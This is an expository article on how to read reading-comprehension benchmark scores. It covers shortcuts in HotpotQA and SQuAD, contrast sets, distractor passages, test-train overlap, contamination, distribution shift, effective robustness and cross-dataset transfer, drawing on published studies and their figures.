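HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard form, a model gets those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The model is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that they used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

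In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that could not combine paragraphs. It read the question with each paragraph separately, then gave the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 F1 on the validation questions, where BiDAF scored 58.3. The best leaderboard result at the time was 69.8. A developer could therefore have reported a gain of almost 9 points over BiDAF on a test of two-step reading, using a model that could not link two paragraphs.

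People could often answer in one step too. On 200 questions that linked two paragraphs through a shared name or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two relevant ones. The researchers then sorted 100 questions of this type by hand. Only 27 required both steps. Another 35 could be answered in one step because the irrelevant paragraphs offered no other plausible answer, and 26 because they contained more information than a reader needed. Eight had only one step, and four had faulty answers.

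HotpotQA also asks readers to compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The shortcut failed when the comparison required both paragraphs, and the single-paragraph model scored 54.5 F1, close to chance. An average over the whole benchmark hides this difference, so developers should report scores for the two types of question separately.

### Contrast sets and consistency

The edits described so far mostly leave the right answer unchanged. A contrast set groups a test question with slightly edited versions that usually have a different answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew each dataset well write the edits by hand. An edit for DROP, a benchmark that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic, might swap the dates of two events and leave the rest of the passage alone.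 The researchers did not use a model to choose the edits, so the sets do not target the quirks of one system.

Their main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right:

consistency = (sets with every answer right) / (all sets)

Suppose two models each answer five original questions and one edited version of each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
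| Edited questions right | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All questions right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pairs with both right | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | 80% | 60% |

Model B would do better on an ordinary test because it answers every original question correctly. But model A is more consistent, since both of its errors are in the same pair.

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) points out that a model's accuracy limits how consistent it can be. If a model gets a of the 2n questions in n pairs right, the number of fully correct pairs lies between max(0, a − n) and a/2, rounded down. A model that gets 8 of 10 questions right must therefore have 3 or 4 fully correct pairs. There are 45 ways to place the two errors, and 40 of them leave 3 of the 5 pairs fully correct. Model B's 60% is what we would usually see if its errors fell at random.

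Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on ten datasets, including these four reading benchmarks:

| Dataset | Original | Edited | Consistency | Humans, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% | Not measured |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% | 76.0 and 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% | Not measured |

Quoref tests whether a reader can tell which person or thing a phrase refers to, and ROPES asks readers to apply a relationship from one text to a new situation. On Quoref, the model lost 15.1 points and human readers lost 6.8, so almost half of the model's drop could be due to the edited questions being harder. On ROPES, the model lost 15 points and people lost only 3.

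Low accuracy explains most of the model's low consistency on ROPES, which was 17.6%. Its average accuracy on original and edited questions was only 40.1%, so if its right answers were scattered at random, about 0.401², or 16%, of pairs would be fully correct. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 F1 where the editors had added reasoning steps but 47.3 where they had changed the order of events. The original questions about order usually follow the order of the passage, and a model could have learned to rely on that.

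### Which questions a model learns first

A training set usually mixes questions that allow shortcuts with questions that don't. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied what a model learns from such a mixture, using several thousand SQuAD items that each had a shortcut version and a challenging version made for the study.

In the first dataset, the shortcut is to pick an answer that fits the question word, such as a year for "when". One item asks "When did Luther graduate?" The challenging passage gives both the year Luther entered university, 1501, and the year he received his master's degree, 1506, so a model has to recognise that receiving a degree means graduating. The shortcut passage omits the sentence with 1501, so 1506 is the only year it contains.

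The second dataset concerns word matching. In the challenging version, a paraphrase that shares few words with the question replaces the sentence containing the answer. The shortcut version contains both the paraphrase and the original sentence. The paraphrases came from machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable questions in the challenging version, 30 required the paraphrase.

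BERT learned the shortcut questions faster than the challenging ones. On the first dataset, it reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with shortcut versions and 350 with challenging ones. With parts of its last layer switched off, it needed 96 units to reach an F1 of 91 on the shortcut versions, compared with 384 units on the challenging ones. When a training set contained both versions, scores on shortcut questions rose first.

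The share of shortcut questions in the training data also mattered. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging test questions from the first dataset after training only on challenging questions, but 55 when 90% of the training questions were shortcut versions. During that second training run, its score on shortcut test questions settled at about 85, while its score on challenging ones hardly moved for the next 800 steps. This is probably because training reduces total error, and once the network can answer 90% of the questions with a shortcut, only the other 10% are left to drive further learning.

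Part of the drop may have occurred simply because BiDAF trained on fewer challenging questions. The training set stayed the same size, so raising the shortcut share to 90% cut the number of these questions from about 6,300 to 630. Training BiDAF on those 630 questions alone would help separate this effect from the effect of the shortcuts. The shortcut passages in the first dataset also contain fewer possible answers, which makes them easier even for a model that reads properly.

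Still, the experiment shows how fine-tuning can produce a large gain without much reading. If most of a benchmark's questions allow a shortcut, a model can improve quickly by learning it, and the gain will also appear on held-out questions that allow the shortcut equally often.

### Plausible distractors for language models

Prompted models do not train on a benchmark's training questions, which may help them avoid its shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) found that these models partly avoid them. They first tested Llama-2-70B on HotpotQA with older distractor paragraphs, which are worded like the question and had fooled fine-tuned models. The distractors did not lower its score, which was 53.9 F1 without them and 54.6 with them.

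They then had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that together lead to a wrong answer. One question asks who remade a 1983 driving game by the company Bally Midway. The fake paragraphs describe a similar 1983 Atari game and name the person who remade it. GPT-4 gave that person's name, although it had answered correctly without the fake paragraphs.

| Model | Original | With fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
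| Longformer, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 82.1 F1 | 62.2 F1 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 77.2 F1 | 52.7 F1 |
| Llama-2-70B, few-shot | 67.7 F1 | 53.2 F1 |

GPT-4 lost 14 points with four fake paragraphs, while people in a small user study had no difficulty. The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-3.5 grew from 4.9 points to 9.5, which suggests that its lead did not come only from HotpotQA's shortcuts. However, the fine-tuned model lost more when all the fake paragraphs imitated the one containing the answer, which suggests that it was matching words.

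GPT-4 can also edit passages to exploit known shortcuts. In Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, GPT-4's own F1 fell by 15% on passages it had edited this way.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, tested newer models on passages with invented facts. They began with MuSiQue, a benchmark that spells out the steps needed for each question. A language model replaced the answer to every step with an invented one, rewrote the passages to match, and added passages that lead to wrong answers. The scores are exact matches:

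| Passages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Invented facts | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Invented facts and distractors | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

For both models, the invented facts lowered scores more than the distractors did. Elsewhere, the paper lists Gemini's score with both changes as 44.3%, which would make the two effects closer in size for that model. With either figure, Gemini's lead over Qwen was at least as large on the altered passages as on the originals, so neither remembered facts nor the shortcuts that these distractors block can explain that lead.

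Yun and colleagues report no human scores, so errors in the machine-written passages could explain some of the drop. They also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varies the proportion of misleading passages in long prompts, including prompts made from HotpotQA, and finds that the harm doesn't grow in proportion to their number. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that were more similar to the question lowered reasoning models' accuracy and lengthened their reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably came from the models treating similar distractors as relevant.

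### Are edited passages a fair test?

One objection is that people don't write passages like these. A Wikipedia article about Tesla, for example, would not end with a remark about Tadakatsu in Chicago. Ho and colleagues list 15 methods of editing reading tests and judge that only six produce examples that could occur naturally. The other nine include distractor sentences and contrast sets.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) avoided this problem by taking their edits from Wikipedia's revision history. They replaced benchmark passages with other versions of the same paragraphs and kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. On SQuAD, the edits lowered the F1 of BERT and 15 related models by less than 2%, a much smaller drop than sentences written to mislead cause.

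The effect was larger when the researchers gave newer models only SQuAD questions that the fine-tuned models had failed after an edit to the passage. On 234 such questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. This shows that errors carry over from one kind of model to another, but not how often they would occur in normal use. Failures were more common when an editor had changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 34.5% of the answerable cases where a fine-tuned model failed, compared with 71.5% of those where all the models succeeded.

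On DROP, the average loss across 13 language models was 22%. I would treat this figure with caution, because editing a number can change the correct answer to an arithmetic question even if the old answer still appears in the passage. Wu and colleagues had people check failures only on SQuAD, where a human could still find the right answer in 86% of the 210 edited passages examined.

The other 14% support a second objection, that people fail some edited questions too. That is a good reason to measure human performance on the same edits, as Jia and Liang did. But human error doesn't account for their result, since adding one sentence lowered people's scores by about 3 points and the models' scores by 20 to 34.

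### Passing and failing

If people can still answer an edited question but a model can't, the model lacks a reliable method for that kind of question. But the failure doesn't prove that its original answer came from a shortcut, because the model may have interpreted the right sentence correctly and then given too much weight to a second, plausible one.

Passing a test for shortcuts is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible edit of a passage. Llama-2-70B, for example, coped with paragraphs that shared words with the question but lost 14.5 points when paragraphs formed a false chain of reasoning.

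Developers can test whether a shortcut explains a gain by giving both models the edited questions. Suppose a small model scores 66% on the original questions and a large one scores 86%. If they score 55% and 60% on the edited versions, the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so most of it depended on something the edits disrupted. If they score 56% and 76%, both have lost 10 points and the lead is unchanged. The shortcut may have inflated both scores, but it does not explain the difference between them.

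Passing a test with edited passages is also weak evidence of reading ability if the model has trained on the same kind of edit. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with distractor sentences, and its F1 on their main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractors from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

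Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, therefore put distractors in random positions and used a wider range of fake answers. But varied distractors do not guarantee that a model will learn the intended skill. When Min and colleagues chose harder irrelevant paragraphs for HotpotQA, their model, which reads one paragraph at a time, fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. After retraining with such paragraphs, it recovered to 60.1, although it still could not combine two paragraphs.

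Training on one kind of edit can help with another. Wu and colleagues found that training on artificial changes to letters and words improved fine-tuned models' performance on natural Wikipedia edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. The improvements were modest. On the difficult SQuAD questions, training on natural edits raised DeBERTa-large's score on the edited passages from 78.5 to 81.5 F1, still about 10 points below its score on the originals.

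## What held-out questions and other datasets can show

Most edited passages test for a shortcut that a researcher already suspects. Researchers can also test a model without editing passages, by taking the questions from another source. A high score rules out more explanations when the test has less in common with the training data.

| What is new in the test | Explanation it rules out | What the test may still share with training |
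|---|---|---|
| Questions, chosen at random | Recall of identical training questions | Passages, writers, reworded questions |
| Passages | Recall of facts from training passages | Writers and their habits |
| Question writers | Personal habits of the training writers | Instructions, type of text |
| Date, after all training ended | Recall of test material from pretraining | Instructions, type of text |
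| Text source | Adaptation to one type of text | Style of question and answer |
| Whole dataset | Adaptation to one set of instructions | Shortcuts that work in many datasets |

A test in a lower row does not always rule out the explanations in the rows above it. For example, a dataset with a different text source may be older than the model and could have been in its pretraining data.

### What a random split leaves in place

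Suppose crowdworkers write 10,000 four-option questions and make the right option the longest in 40% of them, when chance would give 25%. The developers randomly set aside 2,000 questions for testing. A program that only memorises the other 8,000 scores 100% on those and about 25% on the test, so comparing the two scores reveals the memorisation. But a program that always picks the longest option scores about 40% on both parts, because a random split leaves the same pattern in each.

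Splitting by article, as SQuAD's creators did, stops a model from relying on remembered training passages but not on the writers' habits.

A random split may not keep memorised questions out of the test set, because different people often ask the same thing. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for such overlap in three datasets of factual questions. The questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search engines, and those in TriviaQA come from trivia websites. In the versions they studied, a system gets no passage and either searches Wikipedia or answers from memory.

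No test question was identical to a training question. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found at least one match for 32.5% of the questions from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. In one pair, both questions asked who played Pink, but one called the film "pink floyd the wall" and the other "the movie the wall". Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

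Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on questions with and without overlap. These are exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Same question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG, searches Wikipedia | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
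| BART, from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copies the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The program in the last row can only give answers that appear in the training data, yet it did as well as BART, a fine-tuned language model. BART's overall score is therefore poor evidence that it can do more than recognise questions from the training data and repeat their answers.

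Overlap between training and test data can shrink the better system's lead as well as exaggerate it. RAG trailed T5 by 6.5 points on repeated questions but led by 15.4 where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. Its overall lead was 7.9 points, about half its lead on new material. Memorisation may not explain all of the differences between these groups of questions, because answers that never occur in training tend to be rarer and may be harder to find.

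Remembering a question from training should help a model less on a reading test, where the passage supplies the answer. But Natural Questions and TriviaQA are also used as reading benchmarks, with passages provided.

### New question writers

Even if the test set repeats no training questions, the same few people may have written both sets. Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using three datasets written by crowdworkers. These were OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MNLI (an inference dataset similar to SNLI). None is a passage-based reading benchmark. Only 84 people wrote OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%.

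Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base without the questions written by five people, each of whom had contributed few, and then tested it on those questions. They did this for five different groups of five people. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had written only about 44 to 131 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but all five showed a large drop. Results on the other datasets were mixed, ranging from a 9.5-point loss to a 6.5-point gain on CommonsenseQA and from a 4.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain on MNLI.

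Geva and colleagues tested whether some people simply write harder questions. They held out one productive writer's questions at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of them into the training set, keeping its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy on the writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive writers. A few examples should have made little difference if the difficulty of those questions were the only problem.

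When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify who wrote a question, it recognised the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, so it had evidently learned something about how each person writes. The experiments don't show whether the useful information was a clue to the right answer, such as its greater length, or only a writer's favourite topics and words. On MNLI, which has far more examples, spread more evenly across writers, the added examples hardly mattered. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets.

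### Contamination through pretraining

These splits control what a model sees during fine-tuning, but they don't keep test material out of the pretraining data, which for recent models covers much of the public web. That data is likely to include a test passage if the passage comes from Wikipedia. It may also include the questions and answers, for example if someone has posted the dataset on a website.

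Outside researchers can rarely search the training data for test questions, because few developers publish it. An exact search also misses rewordings. It would have found no repeated questions in the datasets that Lewis and colleagues studied, although human annotators found reworded versions of about 30% of the test questions in the training data. Lewis and colleagues used annotators because they expected automatic paraphrase detection to miss some duplicates and wrongly flag other questions. Even finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that the model remembers it.

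Testing the model without the passage requires no access to the training data, but it can't separate memory from guessing or general knowledge. It would also miss cases where memory helps a model only when the passage is there to prompt it.

Questions written after all training ended, such as OKBench's daily news questions, are a stronger control. Newer questions may differ in topic and difficulty, so a lower score on them does not prove that the older ones were contaminated. As with edited passages, the new model's lead over the baseline matters more than either score. If the lead is as large on the newer questions as on the older ones, contamination is unlikely to explain it.

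### Passages that have changed since training

Wikipedia's revision history makes it possible to study familiar passages more directly. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected edited versions of passages from six benchmarks, including SQuAD, BoolQ and HotpotQA. They tested eight models with public training data in three steps:

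1. Ask the model each question without a passage, and discard the questions it gets right.
2. Find the text of the same Wikipedia article in the model's training data, and measure how similar in meaning the edited passage is to it.
3. Sort the passages into ten bands of similarity, and calculate the model's accuracy in each.

Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 71.1% in the most similar band (0.9 to 1.0) and 12.5% in the band from 0.1 to 0.2. Averaged over the OLMo models and all the datasets, the fitted slope was about 66, so accuracy fell by 6 or 7 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity. The slope varied a lot between datasets, averaging 83.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 23.9 on HotpotQA.

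A score of 12.5% seems strange for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Step 1 probably explains much of it, because the researchers discard any question the model answers correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would then score 0%. The BoolQ scores are best read as how often the model corrected its answer after reading the passage, which it did less often when the passage was unfamiliar.

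Human accuracy on four of the datasets did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, so the edits had not made the questions unanswerable. An exact search also found few of the edited passages in the training data, between 0.2% and 8.7% depending on the model and dataset.

However, Wikipedia's editors decided which passages changed, and heavily rewritten passages may differ from others in ways that the similarity score misses. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some lagged behind the best commercial models of the time. The results still suggest that a model can benefit from having seen a passage even when it could not answer the question from memory. If the new model's pretraining included a benchmark's passages and the baseline's did not, that difference may explain some of the new model's lead.

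### New test sets for SQuAD

Developers may also gradually fit their models to a public leaderboard's test set, even if nobody trains on it, because they submit many models, see the scores and build on whatever did well. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested for this by building a new SQuAD test set. They kept the original instructions, interface and passage lengths, and chose new Wikipedia articles from the same list that SQuAD's creators had drawn from. They made three more test sets in the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

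They divide a change in score into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of reusing the old test + effect of the new kind of text + sampling error

The sampling error was small, about 0.6 points either way on the Wikipedia set. That set keeps the type of text the same, so a drop there would mainly reveal overfitting to the old test. The other three also show whether models can handle new sources. Miller and colleagues ran about 100 leaderboard models on the new questions and answered about 1,000 from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples. All scores are F1:

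| Test set | Average drop, all models | BERT-Large | BiDAF | BERT's lead | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | | 92.7 | 77.2 | 15.5 | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 14.3 | 92.4 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 90.6 | 73.8 | 16.8 | 95.0 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 81.2 | 59.6 | 21.6 | 92.2 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 80.8 | 56.2 | 24.6 | 92.1 |

Years of competition had caused little or no overfitting to the old test. Models ranked in almost the same order on the new Wikipedia questions, and a 10-point lead on the old test shrank only to about 9.2 points. The strongest models lost slightly more than the weakest, which is consistent with overfitting. But the human score fell by 2.7 points, the same drop as for the top model, XLNet, so the new questions were probably slightly harder or their reference answers less consistent.

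Overfitting to a test set is different from training on it. Miller and colleagues learned that three of the leaderboard models had trained on SQuAD's public validation questions. These models stood out because their validation scores differed from their scores on the hidden test set, while other models' scores on the two sets matched.

A developer would draw different conclusions from the Amazon results by looking at BERT's score than by looking at its lead over BiDAF. BERT lost 12 points there, so its score of 92.7 on SQuAD greatly overstates how well it reads product reviews. But BiDAF lost 21 points, and BERT's lead grew from 15.5 points to 24.6, which shows that its advantage on SQuAD extended well beyond Wikipedia.

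BiDAF started further from 100, though. BERT's shortfall from 100 grew by a factor of 2.6 (from 7.3 to 19.2 points) and BiDAF's by 1.9 (from 22.8 to 43.8). BERT kept a large lead by either measure, but the larger gap in points does not mean that the change affected BERT less than BiDAF.

Small leads were less reliable. XLNet led BERT-Large by 2.4 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 6.2 on the *New York Times* questions, where it fell from 1st place to 34th. A variant, XLNet-123, lost only 2.2 points on the same questions, so the problem was probably specific to the XLNet submission. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters, but replacing them did not help.

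### Effective robustness

Models with higher scores on SQuAD usually also do better on other texts. To find out whether a model transfers unusually well, researchers compare it with what its SQuAD score predicts. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, adopt a measure from research on image recognition called effective robustness:

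effective robustness = score on the new data − score predicted from the old data

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary fine-tuned models. An effective robustness of zero means the model transfers about as well as others with the same original score.

We can estimate it for Delphi, a system from Apple that trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. Delphi scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 87.7 on the Amazon questions. Miller and colleagues report that the line for Amazon has a slope of 1.36 but not where it starts. A fitted line passes through the average of the points, though, and the models averaged roughly 84.5 on SQuAD and therefore, after a mean drop of 17.4, about 67.1 on Amazon. The prediction for Delphi is

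67.1 + 1.36 × (94.7 − 84.5) ≈ 81.0

and its effective robustness is 87.7 − 81.0, or about 7 points. The rough average does little harm, since an error of one point in it would change the prediction by only 0.36.

Not all of these 7 points come from the extra training data. SpanBERT, trained only on SQuAD, scored 94.6 there and 84.8 on Amazon, about 4 points above the line. A straight line fits these scores less well than a curve, and seems to predict scores that are too low for several of the best models. Delphi's advantage over SpanBERT is about 3 points, and the two systems also started from different pretrained networks.

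A model can have high effective robustness and still read poorly. UnsupervisedQA scored 54.7 on SQuAD and 49.8 on Reddit. For that SQuAD score, the line for Reddit predicts about 35, so the system's effective robustness is about 15 points. Yet only one of the 96 systems did worse on Reddit. Developers should therefore report effective robustness together with the scores.

Awadalla and colleagues applied the measure to more than 350 models, using SQuAD as the old data and 15 other datasets as the new. Fully fine-tuned models mostly fell on one line, whatever their architecture, and model size had little effect. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without examples, were well above the line, meaning they did better on the new datasets than fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD,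 but the two had similar averages on the other 15 datasets.

So a lead of more than 10 points over a prompted model can be specific to one dataset. Some of the lead may come from learning to choose answers of the length that SQuAD's annotators preferred, which would help less on other datasets. For two GPT-type models, effective robustness also fell as the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Effective robustness falls whenever the SQuAD score rises faster than the scores on other datasets, so this drop doesn't mean that fine-tuning made the models worse readers.

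### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, compared two systems on ten reading datasets. DocQA was a specialised network based on BiDAF, and the other was BERT-base with an answer layer. They trained each system on 75,000 questions from one large dataset and tested it on the others. The scores below are exact matches after training on SQuAD:

| Tested on | DocQA | BERT-base | BERT's lead |
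|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.0 | 78.0 | 10.0 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia passages | 20.9 | 33.4 | 12.5 |
| NewsQA, CNN articles | 23.4 | 31.8 | 8.4 |
| TriviaQA, text from Google results | 32.0 | 37.8 | 5.8 |
| HotpotQA | 7.6 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| SearchQA, quiz-show clues with Google results | 9.5 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

BERT's lead over DocQA carried over well to Wikipedia passages and news, less well to text from search results, and not at all to SearchQA. Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT helps most when the text resembles its pretraining data, which included Wikipedia. A 10-point lead on SQuAD is therefore good evidence that BERT answers questions about encyclopedia articles better than DocQA does, and weaker evidence that it does so for other texts. The low scores on HotpotQA also leave little room for a large lead there.

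Every model did much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Even when Talmor and Berant chose the best other training set for each target dataset, performance was on average 31.5% lower than after training on the target dataset.

TriviaQA pairs the same questions with passages from different sources, so it can show how much a change of text alone affects scores. On questions with Google results, BERT scored 60.7% after training on Google results and 48.4% after training on Wikipedia passages. On questions with Wikipedia passages, it scored 50.1% after training on Wikipedia passages and 43.3% after training on Google results.

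Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT-base on each of five datasets and tested it on all of them. The fifth, QuAC, contains questions that one crowdworker asked another about a Wikipedia article. The scores are F1:

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
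| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

In each column, the model trained on that dataset did best, by 11.7 to 24.8 points. A developer who compared it with a model trained on another dataset could report a gain of that size without changing the network.

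Developers can make transfer the goal of a competition. For the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 datasets to one span format. Ten teams trained on six of them, and the organisers tested their systems on the other twelve. Teams could use some development questions from six of the twelve but did not know which the other six were. The best system averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve test datasets, 10.7 points more than the organisers' BERT baseline. A gain of that size on datasets outside the training set is better evidence of general reading ability than an equal gain on SQuAD's own test questions. But the winning system used newer pretrained models than BERT, so the result does not show whether its fine-tuning method was better.

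### Different conventions or harder texts?

A model's score can drop on another dataset because that dataset expects a different kind of answer, even if the model understands the text. SQuAD's answers average 3 words, while QuAC's average 14. If a model gives 3 correct words from a 14-word reference answer, its precision is 1 but its recall is 3/14, so its F1 is only 0.35. Some QuAC questions also need earlier parts of the conversation, which Sen and Saffari left out, and even the model trained on QuAC scored only 33.3.

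Converting every dataset to a common format, as both Fisch and colleagues and Sen and Saffari did, removes some of these differences, since a model no longer has to choose an option in one test and mark a span in another. But it doesn't remove annotators' disagreements about how long an answer should be, and it may also add problems. Fisch and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into span questions by removing the options, and warn that a passage may then contain several acceptable answers.

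The new texts may also be harder for everyone. Human scores are the best check on this, and Miller and colleagues' readers lost only 3 points on Amazon reviews, while the models lost 17.4. In samples, about 20% of the Reddit and Amazon questions required outside knowledge to connect different words for the same thing, compared with 8% in SQuAD. People evidently managed this, so difficulty with such questions counts as a weakness of the models.

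Miller and colleagues also calculated how far scores should fall if the new questions differed in only one measurable respect. On Reddit, the different mix of answer types, such as names and numbers, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, and differences in grammar between the question and the answer sentence predicted a loss of 1.9, but the actual loss was 14.0. Removing faulty questions from the Amazon set left the models' average almost unchanged.

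Another control is to train the model on a few examples from the new dataset. If its score recovers quickly, it probably lacked only the dataset's conventions. This seems to be true of WikiHop, whose questions are computer-generated pairs of a name and a relation instead of sentences. The best of Talmor and Berant's BERT models scored 12.6% on WikiHop without training on it. A model first trained on other reading datasets reached 50.5% after further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples. Talmor and Berant attribute the low score to the unfamiliar question language.

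The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT scored 52.9% when it trained on the WikiHop examples alone. Earlier training on other reading datasets had not helped, and a model can learn much more than a convention from 15,000 examples. Earlier training did help on CQ, a set of real web queries with only about 1,300 training questions. BERT scored 30.8% after training on those alone, 35.4% after training only on TriviaQA, and 40.0% after training on TriviaQA and then CQ, so something it learned from TriviaQA carried over. Testers who use this control should add as few examples as possible and always include a model trained on those examples alone.

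### Shortcuts that datasets share

Good transfer can also be misleading. Suppose a model has learned only to match words in the question with words in the passage, and this is enough to answer 60% of the questions in one dataset and 55% in another. Its score will drop by only 5 points on the second dataset, so it will seem to have learned a general skill.

Sen and Saffari found that, in their five datasets, more models answered a question correctly when more of its words also occurred in the passage. For unanswerable questions, more models wrongly gave an answer when the overlap was high. We would expect both results if the models had learned to look for matching words.

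In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on other datasets reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. They used popular question-answering models trained only on SQuAD, along with several models they had trained themselves. For each of five known shortcuts, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

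They then ranked the models by this reliance and by their scores on other datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. To find out whether the other datasets contain the same shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on each of them and measured how much it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts.

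| Dataset | τ when used to rank models | Accuracy drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation questions | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA were much less reliable for finding the models that avoid shortcuts than scores on SQuAD's own validation questions. A developer who picked the top-scoring model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD, so those shortcuts evidently work in the other datasets too.

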